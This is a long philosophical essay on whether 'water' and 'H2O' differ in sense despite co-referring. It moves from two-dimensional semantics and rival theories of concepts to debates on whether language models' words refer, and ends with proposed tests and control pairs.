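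The reply from the last section is that the speaker's intensions depend on how other people use the words. Chalmers applies this to someone who knows only that Feynman and Gell-Mann are famous physicists. Given full information about the world, this person can find out whom other people call "Feynman" and whom they call "Gell-Mann". As a first approximation, the epistemic intension of "Feynman" picks out whoever is called "Feynman" by the people from whom the speaker learned the name.

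The approximation fails if the speaker misheard and those people were saying "Fireman", but Chalmers expects counterexamples to any such description, as he does for "water". The account could also be circular, since the people I defer to may be deferring to others. Chalmers answers that the chain ends with someone who didn't defer, such as the person who introduced the name. Speakers may also defer only in part. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, which could not have happened if every speaker had meant only what the previous one meant.

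Deference helps less when one word expresses two concepts. Stanley recalls Kripke's case of someone who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the Polish prime minister, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. This person could discover that Paderewski is Paderewski, so an intension that mentions only the name can't separate the two concepts. Chalmers allows a scenario to mark particular thoughts as well as a person and a time, so that we can trace each deferential use to its source. We might then trace the thoughts about the pianist to concert-goers and those about the prime minister to newspapers. But this works only if the thinker already keeps the two groups of thoughts apart, and that separation seems to be what makes them two concepts.

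### Does reasoning alone lead to "water is H2O"?

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker raised a more basic doubt in 1999. They denied that someone who accepts a complete description of a scenario could work out what water is by reasoning alone, as the definition of an epistemic intension requires.

1. A complete physical description of Earth specifies where the H2O is and what it does, but doesn't use the word "water".
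2. To conclude that water is H2O, we also need to know that nothing else does what water does.
3. The physical description doesn't rule out a non-physical "ghost water" that fills the lakes along with the H2O.
4. Scientists dismiss such extras because a theory without them is simpler. They justify identity claims in general this way, and it is a method of empirical inquiry, not something that follows from the meaning of "water".

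Chalmers and Jackson replied in 2001 that the description they use isn't purely physical, and that it excludes ghost water by stating that nothing else exists. A natural answer to the point about simplicity is that chemists need simplicity to decide which description of the world is true. Someone who has already accepted a complete description has no competing hypotheses left to choose between.

This seems to resolve the doubt about ghost water, but a version of it remains. People may judge that "water" applies to the liquid in the lakes partly because experience has taught them how substances tend to behave. If what they learned is a fact, Chalmers and Jackson can add it to the description. But if it is a skill in judging cases, adding to the description won't supply it, and Chalmers and Jackson would have to say that experience gave people the skill without serving as evidence for their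 judgment, much as experience teaches people a language.

Biggs and Wilson, in *Abductive Two-Dimensionalism*, consider this type of objection the most compelling one against the framework. They propose that thinkers reach intensions by inference to the best explanation, which they count as reasoning that doesn't depend on experience. This would allow considerations of simplicity to play a role again, but it defends epistemic intensions by loosening the original definition of "reasoning alone". Chalmers requires justification that guarantees truth, as deduction does, and explicitly excludes inference to the best explanation.

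When people are told that the lakes contain XYZ, they conclude that water is XYZ. An investigator can record such conclusions and compare them with the ones the same people draw about H2O, without first settling whether any of the reasoning is independent of experience.

### "Necessarily" and "knows"

Scott Soames's objection concerns sentences that combine "necessarily" with a word such as "knows". Chalmers and Rabern report in *Two-dimensional semantics and the nesting problem* that Soames calls this the "chief technical problem" for one strong form of the theory. The problem is easy to state using "Julius", Evans's name for the inventor of the zip.

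1. Suppose that whether Ann knows that S depends only on the epistemic intension of S.
2. "Julius" and "the inventor of the zip" have the same epistemic intension. So in every possible world where Ann knows that the inventor of the zip has a beard, Ann knows that Julius has a beard.
3. In one possible world the bearded outlaw Ned Kelly invented the zip, Ann knows that the inventor has a beard, and Julius is clean-shaven.
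4. It follows that Ann knows, in that world, that Julius has a beard. But Julius has no beard there, and nobody can know something false.

The theory therefore makes "Necessarily, if Ann knows that Julius has a beard, then Julius has a beard" false, when it is obviously true.

Chalmers (2006) replies in *Scott Soames' Two-Dimensionalism* that, as far as he knows, nobody has defended the opening supposition in print. On his own account of belief reports, as Speaks summarises it, "Ann believes that S" is true when Ann has a belief with the same subjunctive intension as S and a similar enough epistemic intension. Ann's belief in the Kelly world isn't about Julius, so it has the wrong subjunctive intension. Ann therefore doesn't know in that world that Julius has a beard, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

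Chalmers and Rabern argue that this treatment copes with verbs like "know", but that "it is a priori that" raises a harder puzzle. Let $\varphi$ be "if one person invented the zip, Julius did". Write $A\varphi$ for "reasoning alone can establish $\varphi$" and $\Box$ for "necessarily". Then

$$\Box A\varphi, \quad \Box(A\varphi \to \varphi) \quad \vdash \quad \Box\varphi .$$

Both premises look right. Reasoning can establish $\varphi$, seemingly whatever the world is like, and it can't establish a falsehood. Yet $\varphi$ isn't necessary, because Kelly might have invented the zip. The derivation doesn't mention epistemic intensions, so, as Chalmers and Rabern point out, the puzzle arises for anyone who thinks people can know some contingent truths without experience. If "it is a priori that" works like "knows", the first premise is the one to give up, because in the Kelly world it is false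 that Julius invented the zip, so nobody there could establish it.

This dispute is about what belief reports mean, and it doesn't affect the difference between the concepts WATER and H2O. Chalmers notes that someone could accept epistemic intensions and still agree with Soames that swapping co-referring names never changes whether a belief report is true.

### Conceptual role

Following Stalnaker, Stanley distinguishes what a word means from which facts give it that meaning. An epistemic intension describes what a word means by specifying what a thinker should conclude in each scenario. It leaves open what about the thinker makes those conclusions right. Rival accounts of concepts explain more about this.

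Block defended one of them, *conceptual role semantics*, in the 1980s. It holds that a concept's identity depends on the part it plays in perception, reasoning and action. Seeing rain on a window leads people to use the concept WATER, and a thirsty person who thinks a glass contains water will drink from it. The concept H2O is used in other inferences, such as that the glass contains hydrogen. The theory also distinguishes EQUILATERAL TRIANGLE from EQUIANGULAR TRIANGLE, because a pupil tests for equal sides with a ruler and for equal angles with a protractor. These roles differ even though an ideal reasoner could prove that the two concepts apply to the same triangles.

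The difficulty is deciding which inferential steps count. If all of them do, someone who learns that water expands when it freezes acquires a new concept of water, and probably no two people have the same one. If only some do, we need a way to select them. Work on what a speaker must know to be competent with a term might help. Sakai argues in *Between Coreference and Synonymy* that nobody is competent with "fortnight" without the concept of a period of fourteen days, but that a speaker can be normally competent with "water" without any grasp of H2O. The inference from "fortnight" to "fourteen days" would then be part of the concept, but the inference from "water" to "hydrogen" would not.

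Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke held a related view, that the dispositions of ordinary thinkers fix the sense of a term. Stanley objects that if the dispositions are themselves the sense, the view confuses a meaning with the facts that give a word its meaning, and if they only pick the sense out, the view still doesn't explain what a sense is.

Applying a conceptual-role account to any thinker would mean recording what leads them to use each term, what they infer from it and what they then do. Roles can be more or less alike, so the difference between two concepts should also be a matter of degree. For example, WATER and H2O would differ more for someone halfway through a first chemistry course than for a chemist.

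### Mental files

François Recanati compares a concept to a file in which the thinker keeps information about one thing. WATER and H2O are two concepts if the thinker has a separate file for each. What a file refers to depends on where its information comes from, so a file full of mistakes can still be about water. Putnam's speaker can have two files with the same contents, one for elms and one for beeches. The person who is confused about Paderewski has two files with the same name.

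One test of whether two concepts differ is whether a thinker needs an identity premise to combine what they know under two names. Sakai explains this with examples that go back to the philosopher John Campbell. From "Phosphorus is bright" and "Phosphorus is rocky", a thinker can conclude that something is both bright and rocky. From "Phosphorus is bright" and "Hesperus is rocky", the thinker also needs the premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Sakai points out that the second argument is valid even without this premise, in the sense that its premises can't be true and its conclusion false, but the thinker can't see this until they are told that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

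One could also teach a thinker a trivial new fact under one name and ask about it under the other. A file account predicts that the fact stays in the first name's file until the thinker connects the two files. A conceptual-role account makes no clear prediction, because one trivial fact hardly changes a concept's role.

Files are open to a complaint like the one Speaks made about finer intensions. If two pieces of information are in the same file just because the thinker combines them without an identity premise, the file doesn't explain why the thinker combines them. So a file theorist needs independent evidence of files, perhaps from how a thinker stores and retrieves information.

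### Guises

Nathan Salmon's account, from 1986, keeps differences of this kind out of what people believe. "Water is wet" and "H2O is wet" express a single proposition, which has the substance itself as a part. A thinker always grasps a proposition in some way, or under some *guise*, and may not recognise it when it turns up under another. Salmon analyses belief as a relation between a thinker $a$, a proposition $p$ and a guise $g$:

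$$a \text{ believes } p \iff \exists g\,[\,a \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{BEL}(a, p, g)\,].$$

On views of this type, believing a proposition under a single guise is enough to believe it, so anyone who believes that H2O is H2O also believes that water is H2O, even if they would deny it. These views also imply that people can know without experience that water is H2O. Chalmers replies that even if this is true of the proposition, no reasoning could justify the particular thought *water is H2O* without experience. Soames accepts that people can know without experience that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but he doesn't accept the same for water and H2O, because he treats "H2O" as a description of the substance's composition. Chalmers has also argued that guises create new problems, and Fitts replies that Chalmers misdescribes the theorists who appeal to them.

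The main weakness is that the account depends on guises but barely explains what they are. A guise could be a sentence, a mental file or a conceptual role.

Salmon's view makes a distinctive prediction about belief reports. If he is right, "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true, and people reject it because it suggests that Lois would say "Clark Kent can fly." A thinker who refuses to swap the names may therefore take the new report to be either false or merely misleading. We have to find out which, for example by asking again after explaining that the report concerns only which man Lois has in mind.

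To show that a thinker has two guises for a thing, one would look for a conflict between their beliefs about it. Sakai quotes the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's principle that a minimally rational person who believes that a thing has some property, and also believes that it lacks that property, must be thinking of it in two ways. Someone meets this condition if, without being confused, they say that the glass contains water and deny that it contains H2O. The absence of conflict proves much less, since a person may think of a thing in two ways and still have consistent beliefs about it.

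### Coordination

The accounts so far attach something to each concept and compare what is attached. Kit Fine proposed in 2007 that the difference lies only in a relation between uses of terms. "Cicero is Cicero" and "Cicero is Tully" both represent their objects as being the same, but only the first represents them *as the same*. Fine calls its two uses of "Cicero" *coordinated*. His test is whether someone who understands what has been said could sensibly ask if the speaker is still talking about the same thing. If you say that Cicero was an orator and then that Cicero was honest, meaning the same man, a listener who asks this has not understood you. But a listener who hears about water and then about H2O can reasonably ask it.

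So "water is H2O" could differ in meaning from "water is water" even if "water" and "H2O" each contribute only the substance to what a sentence means. An investigator who examined one concept at a time could miss the difference. They would have to examine pairs of uses and see whether the thinker takes for granted that both are about the same thing.

Sakai reports two objections. Krista Lawlor argues that coordination can't be basic, because it guarantees that the terms refer to the same thing, while empty names show a similar unity even though they refer to nothing. For example, a child who says that Santa is kind and that Santa is old clearly means one person. Bonardi objects that the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" seem coordinated for someone who has no doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus, so coordination depends on the individual thinker and not on meaning.

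### Cases that divide the accounts

All of these accounts imply that an ordinary person who has never connected water with H2O has two concepts, so other cases are more useful for telling the accounts apart. The table omits the guise account because what it implies depends on what guises turn out to be.

| Case | Epistemic intensions | Conceptual roles | Mental files | Coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
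| "equilateral" and "equiangular triangle", before the proof | one, or two if structured | two | two | no |
| "elm" and "beech", for Putnam's speaker | two, thanks to the words | nearly alike | two | no |
| "Paderewski", for someone who believes in two men | two, if scenarios mark separate thoughts | two | two | no |
| "water" and "H2O", for a chemist | two | two, closely connected | two linked files, or one merged file | no for Fine, yes for Bonardi |

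The chemist is a difficult case because he or she goes from "water" to "H2O" so easily that, in ordinary conversation, two linked files would look much like one merged file. It might help to ask the chemist to suppose that the liquid in the lakes has turned out to contain no hydrogen, and so is not H2O. A chemist with two files should be able to sort beliefs quickly, keeping those about thirst and rain with the liquid and those about molecular weight with the compound, whereas a chemist with one merged file would have to work out from scratch which belief belongs where.

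## Can a language model's words refer or have a sense at all?

"Water" and "H2O" co-refer for a language model only if its words refer to something. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known reason for doubt in 2020. They imagined an octopus that learns to use English by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus uses "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land, and its skill with the word wouldn't help it pick out a coconut. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position. Adding images may not remove the doubt, because a model that processes images still has only indirect access to the world, as Schüle points out.

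### Reference from the history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, contrast two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a friend, Luke, sends that sentence as a text message. He has just read it in a very short article, and it is the only thing he has heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

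Luke's beliefs can't explain why his word refers to Peano, since his only real belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. He has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell the two men apart. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word refers to Peano because of its *natural history*. Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. They explain Twin Earth in the same way, since the history of our word "water" involves H2O and the history of the Twin Earth word involves XYZ.

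Suppose a model learns from the sentence Luke read and later produces it. The model receives only strings, but they have the same history as the ones Luke read. If that history is enough for Luke's words to refer, the model's lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen use "Peano" as their example, but the argument also applies to "water" and "H2O". The history of "water" involves wells and rivers and the history of "H2O" involves laboratories, but both go back to the same substance.

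All this depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the central question and don't claim to have settled it. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences from a word, but models are best placed to learn connections between words. It might also require an intention to refer. That would be too strong if it meant intending to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. A weaker requirement could be an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which small children have and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

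Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only connection to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write fluently, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good evidence that text can be enough of a link to the world. But Izzy is human and can presumably form intentions, so the case doesn't help with the requirement they leave open.

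### Why not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against the idea that history alone gives a word its reference. He starts from a theory of explanation on which "why P?" is always short for "why P rather than Q?", and a good answer names something that made P true rather than Q.

1. Why does "water" refer to H2O rather than XYZ on Earth? H2O is in the history of the word and XYZ isn't, so history makes the difference.
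2. Why does "water" refer to H2O rather than oxygen? Every sample of water that anyone has named or drunk contained oxygen. Whatever historical link the word has to H2O, it also has to oxygen, so history makes no difference.

The account can't be repaired by adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H2O and never to pure oxygen. Chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, so the rest of us would have to defer only to their scientific usage, and even that varies. A chemist filling a warm water bath will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but in a study that is sensitive to isotopes, the same chemist will mean something stricter by "water". An account that leaves out beliefs, experiences and abilities has no way to single out the right uses.

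Ostertag's problem is as serious for people as for models, and people's word "water" plainly doesn't refer to oxygen. So something besides causal history must help to fix its reference, perhaps people's interest in the liquid rather than its ingredients. A defender of models could reply that people fixed the word's reference long ago, and that a model takes the word over from them. But Kripke held that taking over a word also requires intending to use it with the same reference as the person one got it from. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts that either is so.

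In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that Kripke's requirement need not prevent a language model's words from referring. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours, but maintains that training can still pass on the reference of proper names and a much wider class of terms.

### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the appeal to history works for only a narrow class of words. "Democracy" doesn't trace back to any object, and it is unclear what place "here" could refer to when a model produces it. This limits what Mandelkern and Linzen can conclude about language in general. It matters less for "water" and "H2O", because philosophers designed the account for names and natural kind terms. Still, Baggio and Murphy think even kind terms are harder to explain this way than names.

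They also point out that models process tokens, which may not be the kind of thing that has a history. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and a tokenizer may well split "H2O" too. This problem seems less serious, because the history could belong to the whole string the model prints. A typesetter who picks out single letters still prints whole words.

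Baggio and Murphy's main objection is that people, rather than words, refer, a view they take from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In their view, a speaker's surroundings may help determine what a word refers to, but facts about the speaker's mind determine how it comes to refer at all. Since they hold that models can't form communicative intentions, they conclude that neither a model nor its words can refer.

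Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's statements true or false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, that should be false however individual readers interpret it. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be *about* whatever it would be about if a person had written it. On this proposal, a model's sentences about water and H2O concern the same substance, although the model refers to nothing. The model might still treat the two terms differently in ways that go beyond spelling. Baggio and Murphy would probably not call this a difference in sense, because they think models also lack the cognitive systems that give people's words much of their meaning.

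### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further:

1. A speaker's intentions and other attitudes are needed for the speaker's words to have a meaning.
2. Language models lack the attitudes in question.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the case of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and thinks she is talking about that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, which means that her intention settled what she said. They extend the point to all words, because marks on paper have endless possible interpretations, and a speaker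 must somehow single out the conventions of one language. The attitudes this requires can be implicit, so a child who couldn't describe them may still have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. A tokenizer cuts up text without regard to units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same vector whether the word means the animal or the baseball bat. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. The same type of network can also process protein sequences, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for the network to register that its data are language.

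The point about "bat" is weak, because a token's activations in later layers depend on the surrounding text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) explains that current models handle words such as "bank" this way. Grindrod also doubts that much follows from the fact that models are trained to predict words. What a word means affects where people use it, so a system that learns to predict words well may pick up information about meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what makes one of a model's internal states about animals and another about sports equipment, and better prediction doesn't obviously explain this.

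Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider two ways of resisting their argument. The first is deference, the idea that the model's words mean what the community means by them. They reply with Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person got the name from a community that uses it for the emperor, but doesn't refer to him because they don't intend to go on using it that way. The second is a proposal from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that doesn't require intentions, on which a system's term refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to a famous boxer. "Water" is an easier case, since most of the information associated with the word comes from a single substance. But Hattiangadi and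 Schoubye also have a more general worry, that few things represent their causes even though everything has causes.

The other reply appeals to conceptual role. Perhaps a model means *and* by "and" if it goes from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and from "A and B" back to each part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electronic AND gate shows the same pattern with high and low voltages. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already stand for propositions, and in their view nothing in a model does. Their argument is convincing for a single logical word but less clearly so for "water". The role of "water" involves thousands of other terms, and few other things are likely to share so detailed a pattern.

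On their account, the outputs seem meaningful because readers interpret them as if a competent speaker had written them. They call this *ersatz* meaning and accept that people can learn a great deal from it. When a model prints "water is H2O", any difference in sense between the two terms would then come from the reader's interpretation.

Grindrod gives another answer to the demand for intentions, based on Gareth Evans's later work on names. Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, from its *consumers*, who only store and use that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Evans required speakers to show an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement and treats models as consumers of every name they use. Models' words would then refer, although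 their reference would depend on people. On Grindrod's version, a model can also associate information with each term, so if it has stored one body of information for "water" and another for "H2O", it has the beginnings of two senses as well as a single reference.

### Meaning as relations among internal states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning requires reference. "Justice" is meaningful but has no obvious referent, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Even a word for something concrete may not depend on any particular features of its referents. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online. A stamp seems to be, roughly, something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards changed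 what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which for a model consists of relations among its internal states. They think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shaped them. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. They also say that finding out what a model's words mean requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data, architecture and training objective don't reveal this.

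They apply this to water. "Water" was meaningful before anyone knew its composition, and the discovery that water is H2O connected the concept to "hydrogen" and "oxygen". In this example a single concept becomes richer, but the theory also allows "water" and "H2O" to have separate roles, even in a system that connects them closely.

### Senses without reference, and reference without senses

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. A model could then have different senses for "water" and "H2O" without referring to anything, although they don't put it in these words. Frege allowed for sense without reference, as with the name "Odysseus". The two terms would not strictly co-refer in such a model, but they would correspond to terms that co-refer for the people who wrote its training text.

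The possibility that a model's words have sense without reference is harder to combine with epistemic intensions. An epistemic intension determines a reference, given the thinker's surroundings. Suppose that a model's "water" has the epistemic intension "whatever the writers of my training text call 'water'". In the actual world, this picks out H2O. So anyone who grants a model epistemic intensions will find it hard to deny that its words refer. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that the right relationships among concepts make it possible to determine a reference. Sense without reference therefore seems to require a thinner notion of sense, such as a role that doesn't determine what the term picks out.

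On the word-history view, a model's words could refer without having senses. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a model that has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop, and uses it to argue that a causal connection to text can't be enough for understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, since they ask only whether a model's words refer. But if a word's history were enough for it to refer, this model's "water" and "H2O" could both refer to H2O and differ only as strings. Showing that a model's terms co-refer would therefore not show that they have senses.

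Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to sharply separating reference from sense. Rhee accepts that a model can inherit reference through text, but thinks that a historical connection between word and object is not enough by itself to count as an account of reference. We judge whether other people refer to something by whether they can distinguish cases, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee calls this pattern a *referential profile* and suggests that models may have a limited, derivative form of it. "Water" and "H2O" could then have overlapping profiles that differ by degree.

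### Lining up two languages

Søgaard argues that models have more than relations between words. His main evidence is that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from separate English and German texts without using any translations.

They first give every word in each language a vector, based only on text in that language. The two sets of vectors turn out to have similar shapes. For instance, "dog" might be close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday", with the German words "Hund", "Katze" and "Dienstag" arranged in much the same way. A program then looks for a single linear map $M$ that lays one set over the other, so that

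$$M\,v_{\text{dog}} \approx u_{\text{Hund}},$$

where $v$ is an English vector and $u$ a German one. In an early method, a second program tries to tell the mapped English vectors from real German ones, and the map improves until it can't. The German word closest to each mapped English vector is the proposed translation.

Søgaard reasons that this wouldn't work if models had learned only syntax or the inferential relations between words, so they must have learned something more. Researchers have also aligned models' word vectors with vectors from image-recognition systems, using very little guidance. Søgaard calls a match with another representation of the world *weak* referential semantics, and a relation to the world itself *strong* referential semantics. He claims there is evidence for at least the weak kind.

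The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that a match in structure is trivial, because if we are free to choose the relations, we can find any structure in any large enough collection of things. Søgaard replies that we aren't free to choose here, because the relations are distances between vectors, which are fixed and which the model uses in its processing. This reply also helps answer the comparison with an AND gate, whose structure is simple enough to be found almost anywhere.

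His first premise is easier to dispute. English and German speakers live in the same world and write about much the same things, so models of the two languages should have similar patterns of relations between words even if neither model's words refer to anything. Texts from Earth and Twin Earth before modern chemistry would align perfectly, and "water" would match "water" although the two words refer to different liquids. So alignment can't show that a model's words have strong reference.

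Alignment may tell us more about sense. A good dictionary translates "water" as "Wasser" rather than "H2O", although German uses both. If alignment does the same, it matches terms more finely than their reference requires. The finer match could reflect a difference in sense, or only a difference in register.

Søgaard thinks that internal structure and links to a community both contribute to reference. He rejects the idea that only chatbots refer, because a chatbot could be an exact copy of a model that isn't a chatbot, and it seems absurd that only one of the two would understand language. Externalists about reference can answer this argument because they already accept that exact duplicates can refer to different things.

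The question about "water" and "H2O" takes a different form on each of these positions:

| Position | Does the question arise? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|
| History gives words their reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | yes, if the model belongs to the speech community | The terms co-refer. Do they also differ in sense? |
| History alone is not enough (Ostertag) | only if models can intend to refer, or needn't | The same as above |
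| People refer, words don't (Baggio and Murphy) | only in a weaker form | Does the model treat two terms for one subject matter differently? |
| Outputs are meaningless (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | not for the model | Which senses do readers supply? |
| Meaning is conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | yes, even without reference | Do the terms have different roles among the model's internal states? |
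| Internal structure and community both count (Søgaard) | yes | Does the model represent one substance in two ways? |

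## What test would separate a difference of sense from a difference of wording?

If a model treats "water" and "H2O" differently, a good test should give one result when the difference comes from sense and another when it comes only from wording. Designing such a test starts with identifying the kinds of difference it might find.

### Five kinds of difference

The simplest difference of wording is frequency. "Water" is far more common than "H2O", so a model will usually give it a higher probability as the next word, and the same is true of "car" and "automobile". No account of sense counts this as a difference of sense.

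A question about "H2O" may get a more formal and technical answer than the same question about "water". That is a difference in tone, which Frege distinguished from sense. Replacing "dog" with "cur" changes the attitude a sentence conveys, but not whether it is true.

A model may also be able to retrieve a fact from only one of two names. It might give the correct boiling point for "water" but not for "oxidane", a rare systematic name for H2O. That could mean the model has two mental files, with the boiling point in only one. But "oxidane" may be so unfamiliar that the model connects it with nothing. Similarly, an extra pair of braces stopped most of Altıntaş and colleagues' small models from recognising cubic metres.

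Differences in inference are stronger evidence. A model may infer "the bottle contains hydrogen" directly from "the bottle contains H2O" but not from "the bottle contains water". On a conceptual-role account, a difference in sense consists in differences of this kind. If senses are instead epistemic intensions, the difference in inference is only indirect evidence, because a chemist who infers "hydrogen" from "water" relies on remembered chemistry, which reasoning alone can't supply.

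Finally, a model may give different answers about water and H2O in the same scenario. If the liquid in our lakes turns out to contain no hydrogen, then water contains no hydrogen, but H2O still does. A model that reliably draws both conclusions, and others like them, behaves as if the two terms had different epistemic intensions.

| What differs | Different epistemic intensions? | Different conceptual roles? | Two mental files? |
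|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | no | no | no |
| Tone | no | only if every association counts | no |
| Access to a stored fact | no | slightly | perhaps, unless the string is just unfamiliar |
| Inferences | not by itself | yes | probably |
| Verdicts about scenarios | yes | yes | probably |

A model can show several of these differences at once, and using "H2O" nearly always changes the tone. So a difference in tone neither establishes a difference in sense nor rules one out.

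### Do "water" and "H2O" name the same thing?

If two terms refer to different things, a model should treat them differently, and it can do so without distinguishing two senses of the same thing. An investigator therefore has to check that the terms co-refer. "Water" and "H2O" are less certain to co-refer than philosophers usually assume.

In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test the idea that people call a liquid water because they believe it consists of H2O. Participants estimated how much H2O there is in various liquids, some called "water" and some not. Neither their beliefs about whether a liquid contained H2O nor their estimates of the proportion accounted well for what they called water. On average, they judged tea to be 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, although salt water is presumably water and tea is not.

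The students may have had poor beliefs about chemistry, but correcting them wouldn't remove the problem. Pietroski (2023), in *One Word, Many Concepts*, points out that a typical cup of tea has a higher percentage of H2O than much of what comes out of taps and wells. Pietroski accepts that one sense of "water" applies to samples of H2O, impurities aside, but sees no reason to think it is the only sense. *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023) distinguishes a restricted meaning of "water" from an unrestricted one that covers water in all its forms, and notes that people often count deuterium oxide, or heavy water, as a kind of water.

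People disagree about Twin Earth. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people a short story about gold, tigers or water and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. In one version of the water story, the liquid on Twin Earth looked and behaved like water but had a different chemical structure. Putnam's verdict that it is not water was chosen by 25 per cent, while 21 per cent said that it is water. The other 54 per cent chose a longer statement, that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, but also a sense in which, if you think about what it really means to be water, it isn't truly water at all. When the liquid neither looked nor behaved like water, 81 per cent said simply that it wasn't water.

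People's answers also depend on context. In another experiment, Tobia and colleagues told some people that a university must supply water (or gold, or tigers) for a science test, and told others that a town requires approval for certain uses, such as filling a home pool with water. People told about the town's rule were more willing to count the Twin Earth substance or animal as the real thing than those told about the university's.

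Tobia and colleagues suggest that "water" may work like "book", which can mean a physical object or the work printed in it. If so, "water" co-refers with "H2O" when it means a substance with a certain deep structure, but not when it means anything clear and drinkable. They admit that their data allow other explanations. When people rated the two halves of the long statement separately on a seven-point scale, the averages across the three stories were 4.73 and 4.39, only a little above the midpoint. People might have a single graded standard, and call the liquid water "in a sense" just as they would call a man of five foot eleven tall in a sense.

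The history of chemistry also raises doubts about whether water is H2O. *Is Water H2O?* (Chang 2011) recounts that Joseph Priestley defended the view that water is an element until he died in 1804. John Dalton gave the formula as HO in 1808, and most chemists at first rejected Avogadro's H2O and took about half a century to agree on it. According to Schummer's (2013) review of Chang's book, Chang argues that the case for H2O has never been fully conclusive. These doubts are about the evidence for the formula. If Kripke is right about names and water is in fact H2O, then Dalton's word "water" referred to H2O all along. The history also supports the case for two senses, because expert chemists used "water" competently while disagreeing about what water is.

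The structure of liquid water gives a more direct reason to doubt that "water" and "H2O" co-refer. Some molecules in a glass of water split into charged fragments, and the rest keep forming and breaking links with their neighbours. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, finds water so varied at this level that "water is H2O" seems false on some interpretations, though Hendry sketches a response. Needham (2000) argues that the large-scale kind unifies this variety, with thermodynamics supplying tests for sameness of substance at that scale. A defender of co-reference can reply that "H2O" names the substance that the molecules and their fragments form together, rather than a collection of identical molecules.

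Because of these doubts, a test on models mainly needs carefully worded questions. A model that denies that tea is water but agrees that tea is mostly H2O is following ordinary usage, so its answers aren't evidence about sense. The investigator can avoid such cases by specifying that the questions are about the substance in lakes, ignoring impurities. It would also be sensible to repeat the test with a pair that doesn't depend on chemistry, such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens".

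### Control pairs

Once "water" and "H2O" are known to co-refer, the next step is to compare them with pairs that differ in wording but not in sense. French "eau" is spelled nothing like "water", but someone fluent in both languages finds it trivial that eau is water. If a model tracks senses, it should treat "water" and "eau" more alike than "water" and "H2O". There is no reason to expect this if it reacts only to strings.

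Other pairs isolate other things. The judgements about sense in this table suppose a speaker who is fully competent with both terms.

| Pair | Same sense? | Same spelling? | Same tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| water / Water | yes | nearly | yes |
| water / eau | yes | no | yes |
| violin / fiddle | yes, or nearly | no | no |
| H2O / dihydrogen monoxide | yes | no | roughly |
| water / H2O | no | no | no |

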